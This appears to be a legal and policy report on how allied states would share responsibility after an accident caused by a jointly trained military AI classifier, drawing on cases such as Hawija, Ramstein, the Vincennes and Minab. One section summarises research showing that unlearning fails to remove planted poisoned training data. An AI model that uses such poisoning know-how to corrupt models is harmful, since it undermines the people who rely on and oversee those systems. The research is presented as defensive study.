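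Proving state control is harder when the user is an armed group. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) argues that the opacity of AI makes it extremely difficult to show that a state directed a violation, and prefers the looser "overall control" test that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used. The looser test could matter if an ally gave the classifier to a militia. It wouldn't change much for C's navy, which is an organ of C regardless of who helped build its software.

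#### Honest mistakes

D would find it harder to prove a breach, because the fishing crew's deaths don't prove one by themselves. In an armed conflict, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If C's crew attacked on the alert alone, they probably failed in that duty. If they checked with a second sensor and it also indicated a submarine, C could argue that they made a reasonable mistake and broke no rule. Pacholska traces the main uncertainty to the law's treatment of mistakes, which was unclear long before military AI. In peacetime C's position would be weaker, because it would also have to justify using force against D's vessel at all.

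The outcome of such a case can depend on the records a state kept. In 2022 The Hague District Court found that a Dutch bombing of a walled compound in Chora, Afghanistan, was unlawful. The state submitted reports with logs from the hours before the attack, but the logs did not support its account, so the court assumed the bombing had breached the duty to distinguish military from civilian targets. If C kept no record of the classifier's version, its score or what the crew did to check it, a court might treat C the same way.

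### When a co-developer also answers

A and B contributed to the false alarm, but contributing to an accident is not enough under Article 16. On the Commission's reading, the assisting state must know the facts that make the act wrongful, and it must intend its help to facilitate that act. The help must also contribute significantly to the act, though it need not be essential, and the act must be one that would have been wrongful if the assisting state had committed it itself. A state that gives material aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will misuse it.

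A's mislabelled recordings clearly do not meet this standard, because A did not know about the mistake and did not mean to help C sink a trawler. B's poor test does not meet it either. Article 16 covers complicity, so it gives D no claim for carelessness.

In *Aiding and Assisting*, a research paper for the think tank Chatham House, Moynihan (2016) reads the requirement of intent less strictly. She argues that a state can meet it by knowing, or being virtually certain, that the recipient will act unlawfully, whatever the assisting state hopes will happen. Wilful blindness, which she describes as a deliberate effort to avoid learning of illegality despite credible evidence of it, can also count. This reading seems sensible because governments rarely help an ally in order to cause a violation. They usually want the ally to win and would rather not know about any violations.

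*Accountability for States' Assisting Other States' Wrongful Acts*, a Just Security reply to Moynihan, argues that human rights norms are more effective for holding assisting states to account. Victims can often bring human rights claims themselves, whereas a government usually has to bring claims under Article 16. However, the families would have to show that A or B owed them duties at sea, far from its own territory, and courts have often been reluctant to extend human rights duties that far.

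*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) proposes a much broader standard, under which it is enough that an assisting state "knew or should have known" the circumstances. The same standard would apply to states that act in concert towards agreed goals. D could then argue that A should have noticed 400 wrong labels. A could reply that knowing about a flaw in a data set is very different from knowing that C would attack a civilian vessel without checking. The three navies' agreed goal was to build a classifier, which doesn't necessarily make every later patrol a joint act.

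The two approaches also differ on reparation. Under the Commission's rules, an assisting state owes reparation only for the consequences of its own conduct. Nollkaemper and colleagues would make each responsible state owe full reparation for harm that cannot be divided among them, unless its contribution was negligible. If D's loss was 1,000,000 and B shared responsibility, D could claim the whole sum from B and leave B to recover the other shares from A and C. That would be much better for victims, but a court might not follow this approach, because Nollkaemper and colleagues write that they do not separate existing law from its progressive development.

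#### A co-developer's own duties

A or B could also be responsible for breaking a rule itself. Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires states to ensure respect for the Conventions. Some lawyers read this as a duty to design and test military AI so that forces can use it lawfully, and not to ignore an ally's repeated violations. On that view, B might be responsible for releasing a model it had not seriously tried to test, whatever C did with it. States disagree about how far the duty extends to the conduct of others, and the United States has taken a narrow view.

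The Corfu Channel case of 1949 is partly comparable. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters, without finding that Albania had laid them. If A had discovered the wrong labels and told nobody, its silence would clearly resemble Albania's. However, Albania had a specific duty concerning its own waters, whereas no settled rule requires a state to warn third parties about a fault in software that an ally operates.

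How the partners organise the project can also change who answers. Australia, Britain and New Zealand jointly held authority over Nauru, and Australia ran the island on behalf of all three. In 1992 the International Court of Justice allowed Nauru to pursue its claim against Australia alone. If A, B and C set up a joint office to train and release the classifier, the office's conduct might count as the conduct of all three. D would still need to show that the office broke an international rule.

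Hosting the classifier and being able to switch it off would not make B responsible under Article 17, which requires a state to actually direct the wrongful act. Tribunals have refused to hold a state responsible merely because it had a power to interfere and didn't use it. B would have to do something much closer to running the attack.

#### The invented case, with different facts

| What the investigation finds | C | A and B |
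|---|---|---|
| The crew attacked on the alert alone, and A and B knew of no fault | Probably responsible | Probably not responsible |
| The crew took every feasible precaution, and a second sensor misled them too | Possibly no breach | No complicity without a wrongful act by C |
| A had found the wrong labels and kept quiet, and the crew attacked on the alert alone | Probably responsible | A's position is arguable, especially on a "should have known" test; B is probably not responsible |
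| C had already attacked two trawlers without checking, and A and B knew this but kept sending updates | Responsible | The strongest case against both |
| One of B's officers commanded the attack, with C's crew acting under B's orders | C may still answer for its crew | B may answer for its officer and for directing the attack |

In the second row, A was careless, B's tests were poor, people died, and D may have no valid claim against anyone. A state is complicit only if the state it helped acted wrongfully, so if C's crew behaved reasonably, C is not responsible and A and B are not complicit. A rule of strict liability, under which a state pays for harm from certain dangerous activities however careful it was, would close this gap. States would have to agree to such a rule, and they have not done so for military AI.

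The fourth row gives allies an awkward incentive. The more A and B learn about C's mistakes, the greater their legal exposure if they keep helping, so they might prefer not to receive C's reports, even though they need those reports to fix the classifier. Moynihan's point about wilful blindness reduces the benefit of not asking, and an agreement that requires the reports would reduce it further.

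D may also struggle to find a court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. It will not decide a claim against A if it would first have to rule on C's conduct without C's consent. D could still protest, or negotiate with all three governments.

### Hawija: flying on an ally's intelligence

There is no public ruling on an accident caused by a jointly trained military model. The nearest cases concern allies who relied on one another's intelligence or bases. On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a site in Hawija, Iraq, where the Islamic State group (ISIS) built car bombs. Planners had calculated that no civilians would be harmed, but the stored explosives caused a second blast that reached far beyond the target, and at least 70 civilians died.

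The official Dutch inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), found that intelligence services had failed to notice the large quantity of explosives. Dutch and American personnel should both have known that people lived as well as worked in the industrial zone. The commission concluded that the responsible American commander had knowingly taken a risk by going ahead despite limited intelligence and a nearby residential area. According to USCENTCOM's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, the CIA agreed that the site was probably linked to ISIS but noted the potential for collateral damage.

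The Dutch could do little to check any of this. *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (Just Security, 2025) describes a coalition that relied on trust, in which the Americans and their Five Eyes partners chose and developed the targets, then passed them to other countries to attack. The Netherlands had no intelligence of its own on the site. It had sent neither an intelligence officer nor a military lawyer to the coalition's air command centre in Qatar, although the United States had told it which staff it would need. The commission found that the Dutch personnel who assessed the strike had acted carefully in moving it from 9 p.m. to midnight, but that the Netherlands had knowingly taken a risk with its staffing.

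A navy that receives a classifier's alert without the model's weights, training records or test results can delay or refuse an attack, but it can't tell whether the information behind the attack is sound.

The Netherlands has answered publicly for the strike but denies that it owes damages. Defence minister Ruben Brekelmans apologised in Iraq in January 2026 for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence" (Shafaq News, *Netherlands admits "error" in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike*, 2026). A month later he told parliament that the government still considered the attack lawful (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme*, 2026). His successor, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), wrote in August that the state is therefore not liable. She refused to pay individual victims, partly because people might then expect payment after future lawful attacks. She said the ministry was preparing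 about €10 million of further projects for the community.

Survivors and relatives have sued the Dutch state. The case was still pending in July, and the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2026) acknowledged that a judgment could lead to individual compensation. The government's position is consistent with its reading of the law, but it leaves families with an apology and no individual payment. Dutch forces had made voluntary payments to individuals in Afghanistan. After investigating a mistaken strike in Mosul that killed university staff, the ministry also apologised to the families and offered compensation, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul* (2026).

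In response to Hawija, the Netherlands plans to seek letters of intent from its regular military partners, before a coalition forms, on matters such as how they report civilian casualties. This reform would suit shared models well. Just Security recommends that every state have people available to verify intelligence from allies, and a lawyer for its own decision-makers. For the hypothetical classifier, C would also need an engineer who can check A's and B's evidence.

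### Ramstein: helping from one's own territory

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the opposite case, in which a state's ally acts from its territory. Two Yemeni men had lost relatives in an American drone strike in 2012. The United States relays data between its drones and their operators through a satellite station at Ramstein, an air base in Germany, and the men wanted Germany to do more to ensure that these operations complied with international law. A higher administrative court partly agreed with them in 2019, but the Federal Administrative Court reversed the decision in 2020.

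On 15 July 2025 the Constitutional Court rejected their complaint, but accepted that Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, even for foreigners abroad. This mandate can become a specific duty to protect them if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger that another state will systematically violate international law. The complaint failed on the second condition. The court gave weight to the German government's assessment and did not find sufficient signs that the United States used untenable criteria to tell fighters from civilians in Yemen.

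The judgment applies German constitutional law, so it binds no other ally. If B were Germany and hosted the hypothetical classifier, D's families could try to rely on the same two conditions. A single false alarm would almost certainly not meet the second condition. A series of attacks on trawlers, with C refusing to change its practice, would make a much stronger case. The judgment therefore gives a host some reason to track how its ally uses a model, but it leaves governments wide discretion to accept an ally's reading of the law.

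Germany had already faced this issue in 1958, when American aircraft used West German airfields for the intervention in Lebanon. The West German government denied that the intervention was unlawful, but it seemed to accept that a state commits a wrong of its own if it lends its territory for another state's unlawful use of force. Running an ally's model in a domestic data centre raises a similar issue, although computing is harder to see and easier to move than an airfield.

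### How allies divide the bill

An agreement among A, B and C cannot take away D's claim, because D never accepted it, but it can determine who ultimately pays. The most developed public scheme is Article VIII of the NATO Status of Forces Agreement, the 1951 treaty on one ally's forces in another's territory. In the text published by the Government of Canada, the visited country is the "receiving State" and the visiting country is the "sending State".

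Suppose a visiting ally's drone crashes into a barn during an exercise. The farmer claims from the host government, under the same rules as for an accident caused by the host's own forces, and so never has to sue a foreign government. The host pays, then bills the visitor for its share.

If one sending state alone is responsible, it pays 75% and the host pays 25%. If several states are responsible, they pay equal shares, but a host that was not at fault pays half as much as each responsible sending state. With two responsible sending states and a blameless host, let *x* be each sending state's share of an award of 1,000,000:

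*x* + *x* + *x*/2 = 1,000,000, so *x* = 400,000

The host pays the remaining 200,000. The same rules give the following results in other cases.

| Who caused the damage | Host pays | Each sending state concerned pays |
|---|---|---|
| One sending state | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| The host and one sending state | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Two sending states | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| The host and two sending states | 333,333 | 333,333 |
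| One of two sending states, but nobody can tell which | 200,000 | 400,000 |

The last row may be the most useful for a jointly trained model. The treaty's negotiators expected that allied forces would sometimes cause damage that nobody could trace to one of them, and they set a formula in advance. The partners in an AI project could also set a formula in advance for faults that investigators cannot trace to one state's data.

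#### What the treaty leaves out

Article VIII would not help with the attack on D's vessel, because its cost-sharing rules cover damage that visiting forces cause to third parties in the host's territory, and C attacked at sea with its own aircraft. The rules also exclude contractual claims, war damage in hostilities to which the North Atlantic Treaty applies, and most claims arising from the operation of ships, except those for death or injury. The rules could apply if A and B brought their own aircraft to an exercise in C's coastal waters and a practice torpedo hit a local fisherman.

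Allies also give up many claims against one another. Each waives claims for damage to property that its armed forces own and use, if another ally's personnel caused the damage while on NATO duties or if it arose from certain uses of military vehicles, ships or aircraft. Each also waives claims for the death or injury of its service members on duty. An arbitrator decides claims for damage to other property that a government owns in its own territory, but the states waive small claims, which for the United States means those under $1,400.

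So if A and C were both parties to the treaty, and C lost a frigate because the hypothetical classifier missed a submarine, C could not claim from A for the deaths of its sailors. Whether C could claim for the ship is less clear. The treaty's negotiators had collisions and crashes in mind, and C would have to argue that the waiver doesn't cover an analyst in A who mislabelled a recording years earlier. A would argue that the analyst was on NATO duties at the time.

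These waivers serve a good purpose, because allies who sued each other after every accident would soon stop training together. But a waiver also removes a financial reason to be careful. This matters more for data labels than for driving, because a driver may well get hurt in a crash, while an analyst who mislabels a trawler will probably never hear about the mistake.

#### Project agreements and the AUKUS indemnity

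When the United States develops equipment jointly with another country, it usually includes a fairly standard claims clause in the agreement. The partners waive most claims against each other for injury to their personnel and damage to their property. If an outsider makes a claim arising from the project, the most appropriate partner handles it, and all the partners share the cost in the same proportions as the project's budget. A partner whose recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence caused the harm pays the full cost.

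Suppose A, B and C fund 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the invented classifier, and an accident during a joint trial leads to an award of 1,000,000. If they share the award in the same proportions, A pays 500,000, B 300,000 and C 200,000. This rule is simple, and the victim gets paid without anyone first having to investigate 400 labels. It would be a poor rule for the attack on D's vessel, because C would pay the least even though it chose the alert threshold, trained the crew and released the torpedo. In any case, the standard clause covers work on the project, not one partner's later operations.

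Under the 2024 AUKUS agreement on naval nuclear propulsion, Australia indemnifies Britain and the United States against liability for nuclear risks connected with the submarine material and equipment they transfer. The indemnity covers risks from design and manufacture, so Australia may have to pay for a mistake it didn't make. A recipient might accept this to obtain a reactor it couldn't build. The suppliers would hesitate to accept an unlimited risk from a vessel that another navy operates for decades.

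| Arrangement | Claims between the partners | Claims by outsiders | Later combat use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO Status of Forces Agreement | Many waived | Fixed shares for damage in the host's territory | War damage excluded from cost-sharing |
| Standard American project clause | Mostly waived, except for serious fault | Shared in proportion to project costs | Generally outside the clause |
| AUKUS nuclear indemnity | Australia bears the covered nuclear risks | Australia indemnifies Britain and the United States | Covers nuclear risks, not mistaken attacks in general |

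If C gave A and B an indemnity like Australia's, C would pay the full 1,000,000 even if A had known about the wrong labels. This would encourage C to test thoroughly but give A and B less reason to do so. C is also the partner least able to inspect A's recordings. It would be fairer for C to pay D first and bear most of the cost by default, then recover part of it from a partner that broke a specific duty, such as a duty to report known faults.

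### Which individual is accountable

NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply" does not specify who is responsible, or even which ally they belong to, when three states build one model. Each state would normally discipline its own people, so C could investigate its crew and the senior officer who signed the approval but would have to ask A to investigate the analysts.

A war crimes conviction is unlikely in the invented case. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a crime only if it is intentional, and a crew that sincerely believed it was attacking a submarine did not intend to attack civilians. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but only if there was a crime. National military law is more likely to apply, since many countries punish negligence or disobedience that causes death.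 Under those laws, much would depend on whether the crew ignored the requirement for a second sensor.

It could be fairer to look for fault in the classifier's approval than in the cockpit. If the senior officer accepted the classifier without asking what kinds of vessel B had tested it on, the officer may have been negligent. If the officer asked and B gave a false answer, the fault lies mainly with B. An officer who signed after a careful review should not be blamed for an error that nobody could reasonably have found.

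Hawija also led to an inquiry into the Dutch detachment commander, over his report rather than the bombing. He had ticked "no" on the form that asked about suspected civilian casualties, because he had seen no "hard evidence". A "yes" would have obliged prosecutors to establish the facts. The Dutch Ministry of Defence later had three outsiders examine whether he had completed the report carefully, fully and truthfully. C's forms should therefore ask about suspicion rather than proof, and about whether an AI system contributed to the decision.

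### What the supplier owes

Companies may have supplied B's base model, A's labelling software or C's displays. Their liability to the governments depends first on their contracts, which can cap damages or exclude uses that the supplier did not approve. A warranty that software meets its specification is of little help if the specification did not cover trawlers.

Victims who sue a supplier directly face bigger obstacles, especially in the United States. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Relatives sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. The United States later settled with Iran and paid $61.8 million for the victims'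 families without admitting legal liability.

The invented attack closely resembles this case, and a US company that helped build the classifier would probably raise the same defence. Outside combat, it might use the government contractor defence, which the US Supreme Court set out in 1988. Under it, a supplier can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

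That defence is hard to apply to a trained model. The government can approve a required detection rate, but nobody specifies how the model will score a particular trawler. A court might therefore decide that the government never approved the feature that caused the harm. The duty to warn is easier to apply, and it gives suppliers a good reason to disclose known weaknesses in writing. New EU product liability rules expressly treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. National courts will have to decide how these rules affect software in a weapon.

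Even when a supplier owes the victims nothing, a government can require it by contract to report faults, preserve records and help investigators. Those duties are probably more useful to C than a right to sue, because C needs to find the other affected recordings before the next patrol.

### Clauses for a joint-training agreement

The law leaves A, B and C considerable room to agree on a fairer result than the default, as long as they do so before the accident. Their agreement would need at least these clauses:

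- First payment: C, as the using state, handles D's claim and pays any award, so that D does not have to wait for the allies to settle their own dispute.
- Final shares: C bears most of the cost, and A or B contributes if it broke a listed duty. A fixed formula applies if investigators can't trace the fault.
- Known faults: any partner that finds wrong labels, a failed test or a dangerous pattern of use tells the others within a set time. The warning does not count as an admission of liability between them.
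- Limits on waivers: no partner waives claims for gross negligence, for concealing a fault, or for changing a model without telling the others.
- Use: each partner states where and how the others may use the model. The agreement covers operations and combat expressly, rather than stopping when the trial ends.
- Evidence: each partner preserves its training records and gives investigators access to them and to witnesses, with security-cleared experts examining what it can't release.
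- Voluntary payments: the partners decide how they will help victims when an attack was lawful or nobody can prove a breach.
- Suppliers: each government puts matching duties to warn and cooperate in its own contracts.
- Disputes: a cleared arbitrator decides what the partners can't settle, since an ordinary court might be unable to see the evidence.

The final shares would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. A supplies the most data and faces the most possible claims over labels, so it will want a low cap. C will want A to pay more, because C can't check labels it isn't allowed to see. They could compromise by linking the cap to access, so that the more of A's evidence C can examine before approving a version, the more of the risk C accepts.

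No published agreement on jointly training military AI appears to contain this set of clauses. The British-Ukrainian declaration is not binding, and the public papers on the AUKUS signature project do not explain who would pay after an accident. The AUKUS partners' unpublished 2024 project arrangement may contain a claims clause like the standard American one.

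## Updating a shared model and investigating accidents

A claims clause is of little use if nobody can establish which version of a model was running when the accident happened. A, B and C will keep changing the hypothetical classifier after their testers and lawyers have approved it, and Wei and Shu point out that even a beneficial update may change a model's pattern of errors. Before the classifier enters service, the three navies should agree on how they will update, withdraw and stop it, because after an accident each will have its own interests to protect.

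### Terms to settle before service

| Question | A workable answer for the invented classifier |
|---|---|
| Who may retrain it? | A runs the monthly training; B and C may train variants under a different name |
| Who hears about a new version? | All three navies, ten days before release except in an emergency |
| Which version does each navy run? | Each navy chooses, and enters its choice in a shared register |
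| How does a navy go back? | It keeps its last two approved versions ready to load |
| What does an aircraft log? | The version, threshold, scores, crew's decisions and the sound itself |
| Who can stop it? | A crew on its own aircraft, and each government for its own fleet |

Each combination of weights, software and threshold needs its own version number, because the alerts depend on the threshold and the software's background-noise filter as well as the weights. When A announces a new version, it should list the recordings it added and give detection and false-alarm rates for each sea, including any that got worse.

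Routine changes can prevent a return to an earlier version. For example, if A changes the format of the sonobuoy data in June, the May version may no longer load. The navies should practise going back a few times a year, using the old weights, software and displays together. Crews also need to know which abilities they lose by going back, such as recognising a submarine that appears only in newer recordings.

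The logs that Wei and Shu propose would work well for investigating a false alarm. But a submarine that scores 0.05 produces no alert, so a log of alerts would omit it. C's aircraft would need to keep all their raw audio for perhaps 30 days so that investigators could replay the patrol after the loss of a ship.

Who can stop the classifier depends partly on who physically controls it. A supplier state can cut off hosted access, as the United States did in June 2026, but C's own copy will run until C switches it off. A and B could still have the right to send C a stop notice, which C would have to obey or answer with written reasons within a day. C also needs a fallback. Wei and Shu accept that a system that shuts down when its model becomes unavailable may be safer than one that carries on, but they consider it brittle if nothing can replace the model.

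### Two versions in the same water

Suppose A fields a new version of the invented classifier every month, starting with version 1 in January, while C approves one version a year. C takes three months to test version 1, so its crews start using it in April, when A is already on version 4. By the following March, A is on version 15 and C is still on version 1. Over those 12 months, C is between three and 14 versions behind, and 8.5 behind on average.

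In October, aircraft from both navies monitor the same sonobuoys and use the same threshold of 0.7. The table shows invented scores for four sources of sound.

| Source | C's version 1 | A's version 10 | Who gets an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older submarine | 0.91 | 0.88 | Both |
| New, quieter submarine | 0.48 | 0.83 | A only |
| Older submarine close to a noisy reef | 0.74 | 0.66 | C only |
| Trawler towing heavy gear | 0.76 | 0.41 | C only |

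A's crew gets two alerts and C's gets three, with only one in common. Each navy detects two of the three submarines. A's version is better at recognising the new submarine and ignoring the trawler, but months of retraining have made it somewhat worse near the reef.

A commander who receives both lists could easily misread them. If only C reports a contact, the commander may assume that C had a better-placed sensor, even though both navies used the same buoys. If both report the older submarine, the two alerts look like independent confirmation, but they come from one recording and two closely related models.

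Version numbers on the alerts would help if the command system also identifies the buoy. A could also choose one common version each year and support it for 18 months, since C would need it for 15. On joint patrols, both navies would use the common version for their shared list, and A could add clearly labelled alerts from its newest version. C could run that newest version in the background to gather evidence for its next approval.

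Commercial models could widen the gap, since American forces aim to get new ones within 30 days of public release.

### The F-35 reprogramming laboratory

Allies already have a working arrangement for updating shared military software. The F-35 fighter depends on mission data, files that describe the radars and other emitters it may encounter so that its sensors can identify them. According to the Lowy Institute, Australia and Britain set up a laboratory to produce this data for their own aircraft. The laboratory is at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where the US armed forces also prepare mission data.

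The laboratory keeps the common system separate from each country's own content. The two countries fly the same type of aircraft as the Americans and use compatible tools, but they can give priority to the threats that matter to them. A similar joint office could suit the hypothetical classifier. Engineers from A, B and C would work on each update together and see the same test results, and each government would decide when its fleet adopted the update. The host country would keep considerable power over the office, as the United States does over the laboratory, which is on an American base.

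Updating a trained model works differently from updating a mission data file. An analyst who adds a radar to a mission data file can read the new entry, check it against an intelligence report and delete it later. The other entries stay as they were, although testers still have to make sure that the aircraft doesn't confuse two similar radars. A trained model has no separate entry for a particular submarine, so an update can damage skills that nobody meant to change, and testers must check for this damage after each update.

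A reprogramming laboratory can build up expertise on one aircraft over many years. Commercial base models are replaced more often, so a laboratory that works on them might have to start much of its testing again with each new model.

A, B and C could narrow the difference by keeping some knowledge outside the weights. For example, they could store the known engine tones of particular submarines in a separate file that the software compares with each recording. C could update that file without retraining the model, and A could withdraw its entries if it left. This would work for steady, recognisable tones, but not for the faint and variable sounds that are the main reason to use a trained model.

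### Taking data back out of a model

If A leaves the project, it can take back its recordings but not what the classifier learned from them. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the recordings' influence by altering the trained weights. Ideally, the altered classifier would behave like one that had never been trained on A's data.

A has little reason to rely on it, given results published in 2025. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, examined language models after unlearning. With methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. When the researchers compressed the models to four bits per weight, a common way to fit a model onto small hardware, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights only slightly, and the rounding undid much of the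 change. A navy might well compress a classifier before loading it onto an aircraft, so A would have to test the compressed version.

Removing corrupted data is no easier. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues planted harmful examples in the training data of image classifiers and language models (*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2025). The unlearning methods they tried did not remove the examples' effects, even with a fairly large computing budget. If an intruder had corrupted A's recordings, B and C could not safely rely on these methods to repair the classifier.

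Lee, Foote and colleagues had more success in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They applied an unlearning method to a language model, added random noise to a copy of its weights, and trained the copy to imitate the first model's outputs. The copy resisted attempts to restore the unwanted ability about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computing. This is progress, but the reduction in computing is modest, and the result might not hold for a sonar classifier.

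A would also have trouble verifying that unlearning had worked. B's recordings include some of the same submarines as A's, so the classifier should still detect many of them after unlearning, and a high score on one of A's recordings wouldn't show that unlearning had failed. A could compare the classifier's scores on the recordings it contributed for training with its scores on similar recordings A had held back. If the classifier did noticeably better on the first group, A's data probably still influenced it. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that unlearning had worked, since a better test might find one.

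#### What full retraining costs

Retraining without A's data is the most dependable remedy. For the hypothetical classifier, B and C would retrain B's base model on the 40,000 recordings that remain of the original 100,000. The computing might take only days, because the classifier is small. Losing 60,000 recordings would be a much bigger setback, especially in deep water. Each navy would then have to test and approve what is effectively a new model, and C's three-month approval process would start again.

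B's departure could be more expensive, because A and C would have to replace the base model itself. Most defence projects cannot afford to replace a large commercial model. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated that the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, cost about $78 million.

Partners can make it faster to withdraw data from a shared model later if they plan for it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, divided the training data into parts, trained a separate model on each and combined the models' votes. To remove an example, they retrained only the model that had used it. This was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as full retraining on two fairly simple datasets, but only 1.36 times as fast on a more complex image task.

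The three navies could train one model per country in this way. If A left, B and C would delete A's model the same day and would not need to retrain anything. But they would lose much of the benefit of joint training from the start, because C's model would learn from only 10,000 recordings. This is probably a good choice for a partnership that expects to break up, and a poor one for navies that plan to work together for decades.

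### The British Tornado shot down in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The Patriot was not a trained AI model, but its software classified objects and its operators had to decide whether to trust the classifications.

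The Ministry of Defence published a summary of the British board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The Patriot software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen indicated that it was heading for the battery. The crew sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The board found several contributing causes:

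- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq.
- The crew had trained to recognise generic threats and react quickly, with too little practice in spotting false alarms.
- The battery was working alone while its communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider air picture.
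- The battery had no codes loaded for one of the identification modes that allied aircraft used.
- The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably lost power.

The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance across the whole war in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that electronic identification was poor, links between air-defence systems were weak, and the system's largely automatic operation did not suit the conditions. There were roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile. C's crews would have the same problem because submarines are rare.

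Scharre (2018) recounts in *Army of None* that commanders responded to an earlier accident by telling Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, but this did not prevent another. On 2 April, another unit's system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Officers gave the order to ready the launchers, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired and killed a US Navy pilot in his F/A-18. The Defense Science Board later called for more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training.

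The causes of the Tornado's loss lay in both the British aircraft and the American Patriot system. An American inquiry with only the Patriot's records might have missed the fault in the aircraft, and a British inquiry with only the aircraft's records could not have explained why the Patriot's software classified the aircraft as a missile.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Nobody has reported that the strike involved a model shared with allies. It is relevant to allies that share models because investigators have had to separate three possible causes: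 outdated data, AI software and human checks.

#### What the UN mission found

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran published its report in September. For the report, which also covers Iran's repression of protesters, the mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and munitions. It counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile.

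The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile, and found no evidence of military use. It also concluded that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that this was a war crime, which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

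In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) says the mission could have argued its case more fully. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that the White House and State Department rejected the findings altogether.

#### Outdated data

The school had once been part of the naval base. According to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), satellite images show that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Just Security reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target. According to Hürriyet Daily News, a person familiar with the preliminary American inquiry said US Central Command had used target coordinates based on the agency's old data.

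The Pentagon has not published that inquiry, so this explanation rests partly on unnamed officials. But several news organisations have reported it, and it fits the satellite images well. Ynetnews adds that, according to the UN report, American forces had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Acting on that intelligence would be a different mistake from using an outdated label, though both could have contributed.

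#### Human checks and AI

The reports about human checks are more serious but less certain. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some analysts had noticed the changes at the site but that the main targeting database did not include them. Three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Those warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

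The role of AI is the least settled part. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. It also reported that Anthropic's model Claude does not directly create targets but works with the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence software, to identify points of interest. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He was giving an informed opinion rather than announcing a finding.

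| Claim | Standing in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit a school that had been visibly separate from the base for years | Well established, though the US government has not directly accepted responsibility |
| The target record was out of date | Strongly supported, but the American inquiry is unpublished |
| Analysts had noticed the school, and officials ignored warnings about old data | Alleged by unnamed sources |
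| Maven recommended the school as a target | Reported by Bloomberg, without a published official finding |
| A person approved the strike | Likely, but no public record shows who checked what |

An outdated record could explain the strike even if the AI software worked as designed. A program that selects targets from a database would treat the school as a military building if the database listed it as one, and so might a hurried analyst. AI could still have made the mistake more likely by producing targets faster than people could check them. Investigators could test this with logs of what Maven displayed and when, and how long each reviewer spent on the target.

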